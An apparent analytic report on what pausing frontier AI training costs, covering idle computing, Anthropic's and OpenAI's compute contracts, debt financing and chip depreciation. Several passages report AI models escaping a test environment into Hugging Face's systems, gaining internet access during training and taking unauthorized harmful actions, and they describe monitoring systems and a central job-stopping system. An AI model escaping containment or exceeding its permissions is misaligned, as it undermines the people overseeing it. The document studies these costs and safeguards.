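The table shows the cost of a 14-day pause of the 100-megawatt, 50,000-accelerator cluster. At $12.5 million per megawatt a year, the middle of Patel's range, the cluster's computing is worth $3.42 million a day. The use of the cluster in each row is a hypothetical example of what a given value of r would require.

| r | What the accelerators do during the pause | Net idle loss, $ million |
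|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 48 |
| 0.5 | Nothing for 2 days, then 10 days of work worth 70% as much as the training, then 2 days of preparing to restart | 24 |
| 0.9 | 13 days of work worth 97% as much as the training, with half a day lost at each end | 5 |

With r at zero, the loss is close to the $51 million calculated for the same cluster using the full daily charge. An owner that left all the machines idle would also save about $2 million on electricity. The two methods therefore give similar losses for idle machines, provided that the computing is worth roughly what it costs.

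Reaching 0.9 in a two-week pause would be difficult. The developer would need other work that was ready before the pause began, used software that already ran on those chips, and was almost as valuable as the training. A result near 0.5 seems more realistic for a developer that has customers but did not plan for the pause, because it allows for a few lost days and less valuable substitute work.

The lost days at each end matter less in a longer pause. If the pause in the middle row lasted 90 days, with the same four days lost, r would rise to 0.67. The total loss would be $102 million, but the loss per day would fall from $1.7 million to $1.1 million. These figures assume the substitute work keeps its value. Patel warns that when developers hold back their best models, their revenue per megawatt can stall or fall as rivals catch up, so the computing a developer moves to its customers may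 earn less by the third month than in the first.

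## The case that contracts and debt make a pause dangerous

On this view, a pause is dangerous mainly because the developer's payments still fall due, and less because of the lost computing. The developer has committed to pay fixed sums for years ahead and must cover them with revenue that its customers mostly haven't guaranteed.

According to Kahn's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, business customers who pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall over time. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted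 revenue still to come, much less than it has promised its suppliers.

A fall in revenue reduces profit more when costs are fixed. Anthropic's computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents of every dollar of revenue, by Sean's calculation. If customers had spent 10% less, the company would have lost $1.7 billion of revenue and saved little on computing, apart from any short-term capacity it could hand back.

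Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same problem in December 2025. A developer has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much that capacity will earn. It loses customers to rivals if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei plans around a growth path near the 10th percentile, which the company expects to beat about nine times in ten.

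### What a take-or-pay contract fixes

In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for reserved capacity even if the capacity goes unused. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion under such contracts. Google's share is $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, and Amazon's is $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, according to Sean. With Microsoft's share, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or $94 million a day, if Anthropic spreads the spending evenly.

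The Google and Amazon contracts have a true-up, a clause under which Anthropic pays the difference if its spending falls below the minimum. If Anthropic stopped using Google's computers for two weeks and its bill there fell to zero, its spending would fall about $630 million behind the average pace. It could make this up by using more later if the minimum applies to the whole length of the contract. If the minimum applies to each year, Anthropic would have less time to catch up and could end up paying for computing it never used.

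A developer that normally spends well above its contractual minimum can also cut back to that minimum during a pause, unless it has separately reserved the extra capacity.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave these three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A training pause is Anthropic's own decision, so it gives Anthropic no right to leave.

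Other contracts let the customer leave after a notice period, during which the rent continues. A 90-day notice period therefore saves the customer no rent during a two-week pause. A contract may instead set a termination fee, which the supplier will want to be large enough to repay its own lenders. Without such a clause, the customer has to negotiate an exit, and the supplier can ask for almost all of the remaining minimum, less whatever it expects to earn from the next customer.

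A right to sublet lets the tenant bring in another user and put that user's payments towards its own rent. The tenant usually still owes the full rent if the new user fails to pay. Lenders may also want a say in who uses the machines, because the machines secure the loan.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Reports on Anthropic's prospectus differ by hundreds of billions of dollars on the company's total commitments, because they count different things and because the company kept signing contracts while journalists were compiling the totals.

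Kahn's $475 billion figure covers cloud computing purchases. Kahn calls it a minimum, but it includes the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might pay SpaceX under agreements Anthropic can leave early. Chip leases raise Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion, probably by adding $125 billion of rent on chips and the top estimate of $150 billion for Google TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

Forlini counts the same future TPU capacity, at $125–150 billion, but adds it to $417 billion of other agreements. Forlini dates those agreements to December 31, 2025, which can't be right. Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Six months later, the two figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion.

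Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases on 2 November. Eight days later, the company raised it to $900.9 billion. About half of this is rent on leases that had not started by the end of September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of those leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

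| Total, $ billion | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | Kahn | Cloud computing, including the most Anthropic could pay SpaceX |
| 542–567 | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements plus TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
| Up to 750 | Kahn | The $475 billion plus chip leases and, probably, the later TPU capacity |
| 671.5 | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts at face value, without data centre leases |
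| 900.9 | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing |

AIStockWire leaves out data centre leases because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing, so including both could count the same money twice. It marks $441.7 billion of its $671.5 billion total as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable.

The risk of a pause depends more on the size of the next payments than on the total. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, or $194 million a day. That is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $184 million a day. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so the payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. These rising payments are why the company says it has to grow, and they would make a pause in 2028 riskier than the same pause today unless revenue had risen as fast.

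Less is known about OpenAI, which has not published a prospectus. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts. *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) gave a similar total of $750 billion in September. The largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. The suppliers' filings and company announcements do not show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the contracts AIStockWire counts. OpenAI can cancel part of the other $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras.

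OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). Spread evenly, it would cost OpenAI $164 million a day, although the bill will start lower if Oracle delivers the capacity in stages. Oracle has to raise money before it can deliver, and *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that it raised $20 billion in November 2026. The funding consists of shares, bonds and credit from Oracle's own suppliers, according to *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (EconoTimes, 2026). If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe its bondholders.

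### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easier to leave, since either company could originally end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the three-year total at nearly $45 billion.

The two companies enlarged the deal several times up to October. Anthropic could now pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and the monthly bill rises to about $3.1 billion in December 2026, or $102 million a day. Under the new exit terms, Zinner reports, neither side can cancel until initial periods end in January and March 2027, and the 90 days' notice comes after that. If Anthropic had to stop all its work at SpaceX's sites in December 2026, it could not save any of this rent before April 2027.

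Once the initial periods are over, giving notice would commit Anthropic to three more months of rent, or $9.3 billion at the full rate. Giving notice would make no sense for a two-week pause but might for a year-long one, though Anthropic would then lose the machines and have to find others when training resumed.

SpaceX can also end the contract. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*), so a short notice period is a risk for both companies. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026) that Anthropic executives have told analysts the contract will not run beyond the middle of 2027, and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, would be happy to take all the capacity back. If the contract does end by then, most of the $120.5 billion will never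 fall due, and any total that includes the full amount is far too high.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's TPUs

Debt makes the payments stricter, because the supplier has to repay a lender on the lender's schedule. In the best-documented case, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy just over one gigawatt of Google TPU systems for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the deal works.

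Anthropic first agreed to lease the systems for five years. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy the racks, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

The investors, led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, hold three classes of debt, or tranches. The A1 tranche is $6 billion and pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. A2 is $24 billion at 5.75%, and B is $4.5 billion at 8.5%. After a default, the A1 and A2 investors get their money back before the B investors do. The chip company Broadcom has also promised to cover part of the A1 and A2 investors' losses, an arrangement called a backstop, which the B investors don't have.

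The table shows roughly what the vehicle needs from Anthropic each day if it is funded entirely by debt, the racks are worth nothing after five years, and government bonds yield 4%.

| Payment | Calculation | $ million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the loans | $34.5 billion ÷ 1,825 days | 18.90 |
| Interest on A2 | $24 billion × 5.75% ÷ 365 | 3.78 |
| Interest on B | $4.5 billion × 8.5% ÷ 365 | 1.05 |
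| Interest on A1 | $6 billion × 5% ÷ 365 | 0.82 |
| Total | | 24.55 |

The total over a 14-day pause is $344 million, or about $2.5 million a day for each 100 megawatts. That is close to the $2.6 million a day for hardware and interest in the 50,000-chip cluster priced earlier, because both amounts are mainly the price of the machines spread over a few years. But an owner that bought its cluster with cash can record depreciation during a pause without paying anyone, whereas Anthropic still has to pay rent.

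The actual cost will be below $24.55 million a day for some time, because the vehicle borrows in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects it to have drawn about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Interest also falls as the vehicle repays the debt.

The interest rates give some idea of how risky lenders think Anthropic is. B investors get 2.75 percentage points more than A2 investors, partly because they have no backstop from Broadcom and partly because they are repaid last. On the $24 billion of A2 debt, that difference is worth $660 million a year, so the backstop saves at most that much. Still, some investors lent $4.5 billion without a backstop from Broadcom, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected Anthropic to stop paying.

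Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for the quarterly fees on an equipment lease (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After a year, $1 billion of unpaid rent would have grown to $1.09 billion at the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one. This arrangement would help a developer that was short of cash during a pause, but the developer would owe more when the pause ended.

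Chip leases are a large part of what Anthropic owes. Its equipment leases with Broadcom come to $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

### How lenders paid for the buildings

Epoch AI counts $15.2 billion of debt for the five data centres that are to house the TPUs, which have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a data-centre developer and operator, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

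The terms are clearest at Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site that the developer TeraWulf is building with $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75%. Interest alone is about $680,000 a day. Fluidstack's first lease there lasts ten years, twice as long as the lease on the TPUs, so someone will have to fill the buildings with new machines halfway through. Google's promise takes effect for each building only when its lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction.

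### Who loses if the tenant stops paying

If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale would go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and the B investors would get whatever was left. If the sale didn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom would cover the shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion.

The example below assumes that Anthropic defaults with all $34.5 billion outstanding. This is close to the worst case, because the vehicle will repay some of the debt before it finishes borrowing.

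| Sale price of the racks, $ billion | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

Broadcom therefore bears most of the risk. The senior investors lose money only if the racks are nearly worthless or Broadcom can't pay. Anthropic would lose the machines and would probably find it very hard to borrow or rent from anyone else.

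A default at the data centres would involve more companies. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack might be unable to pay the project companies, and Google would have to step in. At Lake Mariner, Google could either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment towards the debt. If Google's support fell short, the lenders could take the building.

These protections work best when one tenant fails while others still want computing capacity. They would be weaker if a government or an agreement between developers stopped frontier training everywhere, because many racks might then come on the market at once. Broadcom and Google also sell to the AI industry, so a shock that bankrupted a tenant would probably hurt them too. Google could cover a large loss with income from its other businesses, but smaller suppliers could not.

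Some of those suppliers depend almost entirely on a few customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculate that the AI developers' largest commitments equal 9.9 times a year's revenue at Oracle and 3,133 times at Nscale, a young cloud company. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, while investors had been hearing a figure of about $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. The gap arose because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently, and OpenAI had not missed a payment. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the fall, but investors do seem to use the developers' revenue to judge whether the suppliers will get paid.

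Lenders may also be growing more cautious. According to Stanciuc, Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk was arguing that SpaceX is safer than such companies, so his claim is not neutral evidence.

### Power contracts

Power contracts can outlast everything in a data centre except the building. Some of Anthropic's arrangements for power and data centres run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year, according to Global Data Center Hub. They include take-or-pay payments for computing. Anthropic also pays for fuel at some planned sites that will have their own gas-fired power stations, with no cap on the cost. Separately, it has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre provider's contract to buy electricity.

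Long contracts help the seller borrow. A company that builds a power station for one data centre needs a customer who will pay for decades, and it may have no other use for the plant if that customer leaves. The chips the plant powers will need replacing several times in that period.

A power contract often charges separately for capacity, which covers the power station or grid connection, and for energy, which covers the electricity or fuel that the site uses. The capacity charge continues during a pause, while the energy charge falls when the machines stop, unless the contract sets a minimum. If a minimum charge covered 80% of the normal bill for the 50,000-chip cluster, a 14-day pause could save at most $0.5 million on electricity, compared with $1.9 million without the minimum. This hardly changes the cost of a short pause, but a minimum charge costs far more if a site stands half empty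 for years.

Where Anthropic pays for gas, a pause saves money because the power station burns less. The uncapped fuel cost is a greater danger in normal operation, when gas prices may rise, than in a pause.

### Why a short pause need not break these contracts

A tenant defaults when it fails to pay, and a short training pause need not stop Anthropic from paying. It pays SpaceX for access to computers and AI XPV Platform for the use of racks, whether those machines are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. During a two-week pause, it keeps serving its existing models and collecting revenue from them. The rent is due on the same day, and the lenders receive the same amount.

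Anthropic's own pause after the July incidents does not seem to have deterred its suppliers. SpaceX kept enlarging its contract until October, and Anthropic's total commitments were still rising in November. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing, since investors had lent almost $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. But that evidence comes from a period when lenders were eager, and if Musk is right, they have since become much less willing to lend.

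A pause could still delay new funding that Anthropic has been promised. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by December 2030, but it can defer the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets for the preceding 12 months. Amazon will provide a further $15 billion in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A two-week pause would barely affect a year's revenue, but a nine-month pause, with no new model to sell while rivals released theirs, might well cause Anthropic to miss a target just as its bills were rising.

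The contracts matter more when nobody knows how long a pause will last, because executives must decide whether to keep paying for machines they may not use for months. Large fixed bills also give them a reason to restart training before the safety work is finished, and that pressure can begin long before the company risks missing a payment.

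## How much computing the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and Anthropic once, and in November Anthropic postponed a new training run. Both companies kept serving customers throughout. Neither appears to have published the fraction of its computing that a pause halted (the stopped share, s), but their accounts of which work stopped and which continued are enough for a rough estimate.

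### OpenAI in July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The halt probably included a lot of reinforcement learning, because models practise programming by running code. Engineers restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided one by one which workloads could resume.

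OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs went ahead, partly to collect evidence on whether the large one would be safe.

Other work stopped because of a new model's capabilities. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework. It then required its strictest security for all work on Astra and on models built for cyber tasks. Some Astra training already met the standard, but "a significant number of workloads" stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

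According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development at that level. In practice, OpenAI kept training Astra wherever the security was good enough, so an estimate of the share of computing that stopped would have been too high if it was based on the wording of the pause trigger.

Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

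On cost, OpenAI wrote only that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it gave no figure. The phrase may cover engineers' time and new equipment as well as idle accelerators, so it is not evidence that the idle time alone was expensive.

These stops lasted for different lengths of time, so multiplying s by T for each stop and adding the results is more accurate than using a single pair of values. For example, if a developer halts 20% of its computing for 14 days and another 5% for 30 days, it loses 2.8 days of the whole company's computing from the first stop and 1.5 days from the second, or 4.3 days in total.

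### OpenAI in September

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more kinds of work. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company also stopped running those models with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running normally, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

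The stop on tools may have mattered a good deal, because OpenAI's researchers sometimes use very large numbers of agents. 日本時事新聞 mentions a team of 10,000 agents that OpenAI assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Halting such work frees accelerators that were not being used for training.

It is less clear whether pretraining stopped. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) refers to the training of the most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed. A model in pretraining predicts text and has no tools to misuse, so OpenAI had less reason to stop it. If pretraining continued, the share of computing that stopped could have been half of what "paused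 training" suggests, or less.

Some of the halted computing also went into the repair work. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute" and says it used the company's strongest models. The testing was an exception to the stop on tools, and it counts towards the redeployment share, r, in the formula.

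The September pause had another cost, separate from idle time, because OpenAI cancelled the run. According to TechSpot, OpenAI will not resume training the model that reached the internet and plans a new run with more alignment work. The computing already used on the cancelled run is largely lost. If that run had been going for 30 days, repeating it would take 30 days on the same cluster, almost three times the length of the pause. OpenAI can presumably start again from the pretrained model, which would limit the loss to the reinforcement learning.

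At the end of November, OpenAI said the pause had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This refers to losing ground to rivals, not to idle machines.

### Anthropic in the summer

Anthropic's pause was probably the smallest. After the incidents it disclosed in July, the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly paused its own tests. By 1 September most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still paused.

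Nolan describes the same events more broadly, as a pause in the training of unreleased models. The difference affects the stopped share, s. A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with their tools and grader, and a single run usually draws on many environments. If Anthropic removed the risky ones and kept training on the rest, the accelerators may never have stopped, in which case s would be close to zero.

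千龙网 gives an intermediate account, in which Anthropic froze some environments and paused non-essential training. That would have freed some accelerators, but probably not many.

Anthropic had a reason to choose what to pause by environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents partly to the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions. Reinforcement learning can accidentally reward such behaviour, but ordinary pretraining does not, so there was little reason to pause pretraining.

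Few people outside Anthropic seem to have noticed the pause at the time. In mid-August, when Anthropic had probably already paused some of its training, The Next Web contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. This lack of notice is consistent with Anthropic having stopped only a small share of its computing, though customers would not have noticed a large share stopping either, as long as Claude kept working.

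### Stopped, postponed and slowed work

Stopping a job partway through is the kind of pause most likely to leave machines idle, because it usually happens without warning. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning and its September pause both interrupted running jobs.

A postponed job causes less idle time, because the accelerators can continue their earlier work. Examples include OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and Anthropic's next pretraining run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The start may slip further if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by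 January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The delay could still affect more computing than any of the pauses. If Anthropic had set aside 20% of its computing for this run, a six-week delay would equal 8.4 days of the whole company's computing. But Anthropic chose the new date and could plan for it. Smaller internal research is continuing, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). That research can use many of the same machines. The main danger is that a new cluster arrives on schedule when the run planned for it has been delayed. Its owner would start charging rent, and the cluster would have no earlier job to continue running.

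Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work during the delay. This suggests more strongly than the earlier transfer of product engineers that the people who run frontier training can do useful work while it is on hold. But it may leave fewer people to design experiments for the spare accelerators.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. Investors therefore don't seem to have expected idle machines to be ruinously expensive, although the shares may have risen for other reasons despite the cost.

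Postponed starts may become routine. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that requirement, late documents would delay the run. According to AiSeek, Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next one. This need not idle any accelerators, since researchers can keep working with the older model until then.

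### Monitoring and the investigation

New safeguards can also slow a job without stopping it. OpenAI's expanded monitoring runs detectors on a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covered, though the amount varied a lot by workload.

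That is 20% of the monitored inference, not of the company's total computing. Suppose 70% of the computing in a reinforcement learning run goes into generating attempts and the software monitors all of it. Monitoring then adds 14% to the computing the run needs (0.2 × 0.7). On a cluster of fixed size, a 90-day run would take nearly 13 days longer. Over one long run, this safeguard can use about as much computing as a two-week pause of the same cluster would leave idle. That computing doesn't count toward the net idle loss, because the accelerators are working and the developer gets monitoring for the money.

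The amount of computing that monitoring adds across the company depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors, which The Next Web notes OpenAI did not disclose. If monitored inference made up 30% of its computing, monitoring would require a further 6%. In August the system covered OpenAI's stronger models during training and evaluations with tools, and Astra whenever it was used with tools. By November OpenAI was monitoring all frontier-model inference in its research environments, according to 日本時事新聞, so monitoring probably uses more computing in total even if the rate is still 20%. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

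The only dollar figure connected with the first pause is for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing OpenAI used for it probably cost $4–15 million, as Forlini reports. That is about what the 50,000-chip cluster costs for one to four days, at $3.7 million a day. The figure is an outside estimate, made before OpenAI had published a full account of the incident, and it covers computing that OpenAI used rather than computing that stood idle. OpenAI would have needed to investigate even if it had not paused any training, so the figure is not the cost of the pause and is probably far below it.

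### Limits on the stopped share

A developer that keeps serving customers can stop at most the computing it uses for everything else. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers. If the customer share was only a little below a third, halting every experiment, evaluation and training run would have stopped about 70% of Anthropic's computing. This estimate uses shares of spending, which differ slightly from shares of accelerators because some computing costs more, but they are the best guide available.

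OpenAI has published no similar split for 2026. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. That also gives a ceiling of about 70%, although OpenAI has far more customers now, so the research share may have fallen.

None of the pauses came near this ceiling, because all of them let some research continue. Epoch AI also found that the final training runs of released models used a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released. If that still holds, a pause that stopped only the final runs would halt less than half of the 70%, or under 35% of the company's computing. But the estimate is two years old, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, so final runs may now use a larger share.

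The table gives the resulting rough ranges for each pause, assuming that research takes 70% of each company's computing. The share of research that stopped is a guess based on the descriptions above. The last column multiplies s by the length of the pause.

| Pause | Share of research halted | Stopped share, s | Days of the whole company's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August, 14 days | 10–40% | 7–28% | 1.0–3.9 |
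| OpenAI, September, 11 days | 20–80% | 14–56% | 1.5–6.2 |
| Anthropic, summer, assumed 28 days | 0–10% | 0–7% | 0–2.0 |

The low figure for August fits a pause that affected only the last stage of training for a few models, while the high figure allows for the Astra work that was waiting to move. The August row leaves out stops that began in July and workloads that stayed paused after the two weeks, so the true total in the last column may be higher.

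The low figure for September would be right if pretraining continued and most experiments used smaller models. The high figure would be right only if OpenAI stopped pretraining too and had been doing most of its research on its strongest models. A stopped share of around a third seems more plausible than either. The pause covered evaluations and internal use as well as training, but researchers test many ideas on smaller models first because it is cheaper, and OpenAI had no safety reason to stop that work.

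Anthropic's training pause lasted several weeks but probably idled much less computing than OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Even the upper figure for Anthropic is small by comparison, and the true amount could realistically be zero, because Anthropic may have kept all its accelerators busy with other environments.

### The figures that would settle it

The most useful disclosure would be a daily count of accelerator-hours by type of use, from a week before a pause to a week after it. The categories could be serving customers, final training runs, experiments, safety work and idle time. The fall in training and experiments would give the share of computing that stopped, and the rise in other work would show how quickly the developer moved the machines to it. The count would not show how much the new work was worth, which is the harder part of r to estimate, but it would rule out many possible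 values of r.

Ordinary company accounts are too coarse to show how much computing a pause stopped. A two-week pause that halts 20% of a developer's computing stops the equivalent of 2.8 days of its total computing, or about 3% of a quarter's. At a company whose computing bill is growing as fast as Anthropic's, nobody could detect a change that small in quarterly figures that split computing spending between research and serving customers.

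OpenAI should be able to produce the daily count. According to 日本時事新聞, it now has a central system, called Control Room, that manages its research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so OpenAI presumably knows which jobs are running and how many accelerators each uses. It could publish percentages instead of absolute numbers to reveal less to rivals about the size of its clusters.

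## How fast AI chips lose value

The cost of each idle day depends on how quickly the hardware loses value. The ledger for the 50,000-chip cluster assumes that the hardware lasts four years, and on that assumption depreciation makes up 56% of the daily charge. The largest technology companies mostly use five or six years in their accounts, though some investors think two or three would be more honest.

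### Straight-line and economic depreciation

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, the equal daily charge used in the ledger. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that managers choose the useful life, so a company can report higher profits by lengthening it, without any change in its business. The table applies three useful lives to the $35,000 chip from the earlier example, assuming no resale value. The last column applies the same lives to all the hardware in the 50,000-chip cluster and leaves other costs unchanged.

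| Useful life | Charge per chip per day | Chip's value in the accounts after 3 years | Cluster's full daily charge, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $32 | $0 | 4.35 |
| 5 years | $19 | $14,000 | 3.25 |
| 6 years | $16 | $17,500 | 2.98 |

Cutting a chip's assumed life from six years to three doubles its depreciation charge and raises the cluster's total charge by 46%. Under the full-charge method, a 14-day pause would then cost $61 million instead of $42 million, although the owner would pay the same bills and have the same machines.

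Resale value can cancel out much of this difference, as Cooper (2026) notes in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. If the $35,000 chip sells for $15,000 after three years, the charge is $18 a day, slightly less than for a chip kept for five years and then scrapped.

Economic depreciation is the actual fall in what a chip could earn or sell for, and it rarely follows a straight line. On the curve that Cottier and colleagues used, a chip keeps 52% of its value after two years and 20% after five. Straight-line depreciation over six years would give 67% and 17%. So a company can be right that its chips will work for six years and still record too little depreciation in the first few. The true curve may be steeper, because they measured progress in 32-bit arithmetic and left out gains from the less precise number formats that newer chips handle well.

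### The lives that companies use

The table gives the useful lives of servers in company filings after a series of changes between 2022 and 2025.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest | Cut from 6 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in 2025 |
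| Oracle | 6 years | Raised from 5 in 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | In use since 2023 |

Nearly all the changes lengthened the useful lives. Amazon raised its figure from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Microsoft said it lengthened its figure in 2022 because better software let it run its equipment more efficiently. Amazon said it cut its figure in 2025 because technology was developing faster, especially in AI.

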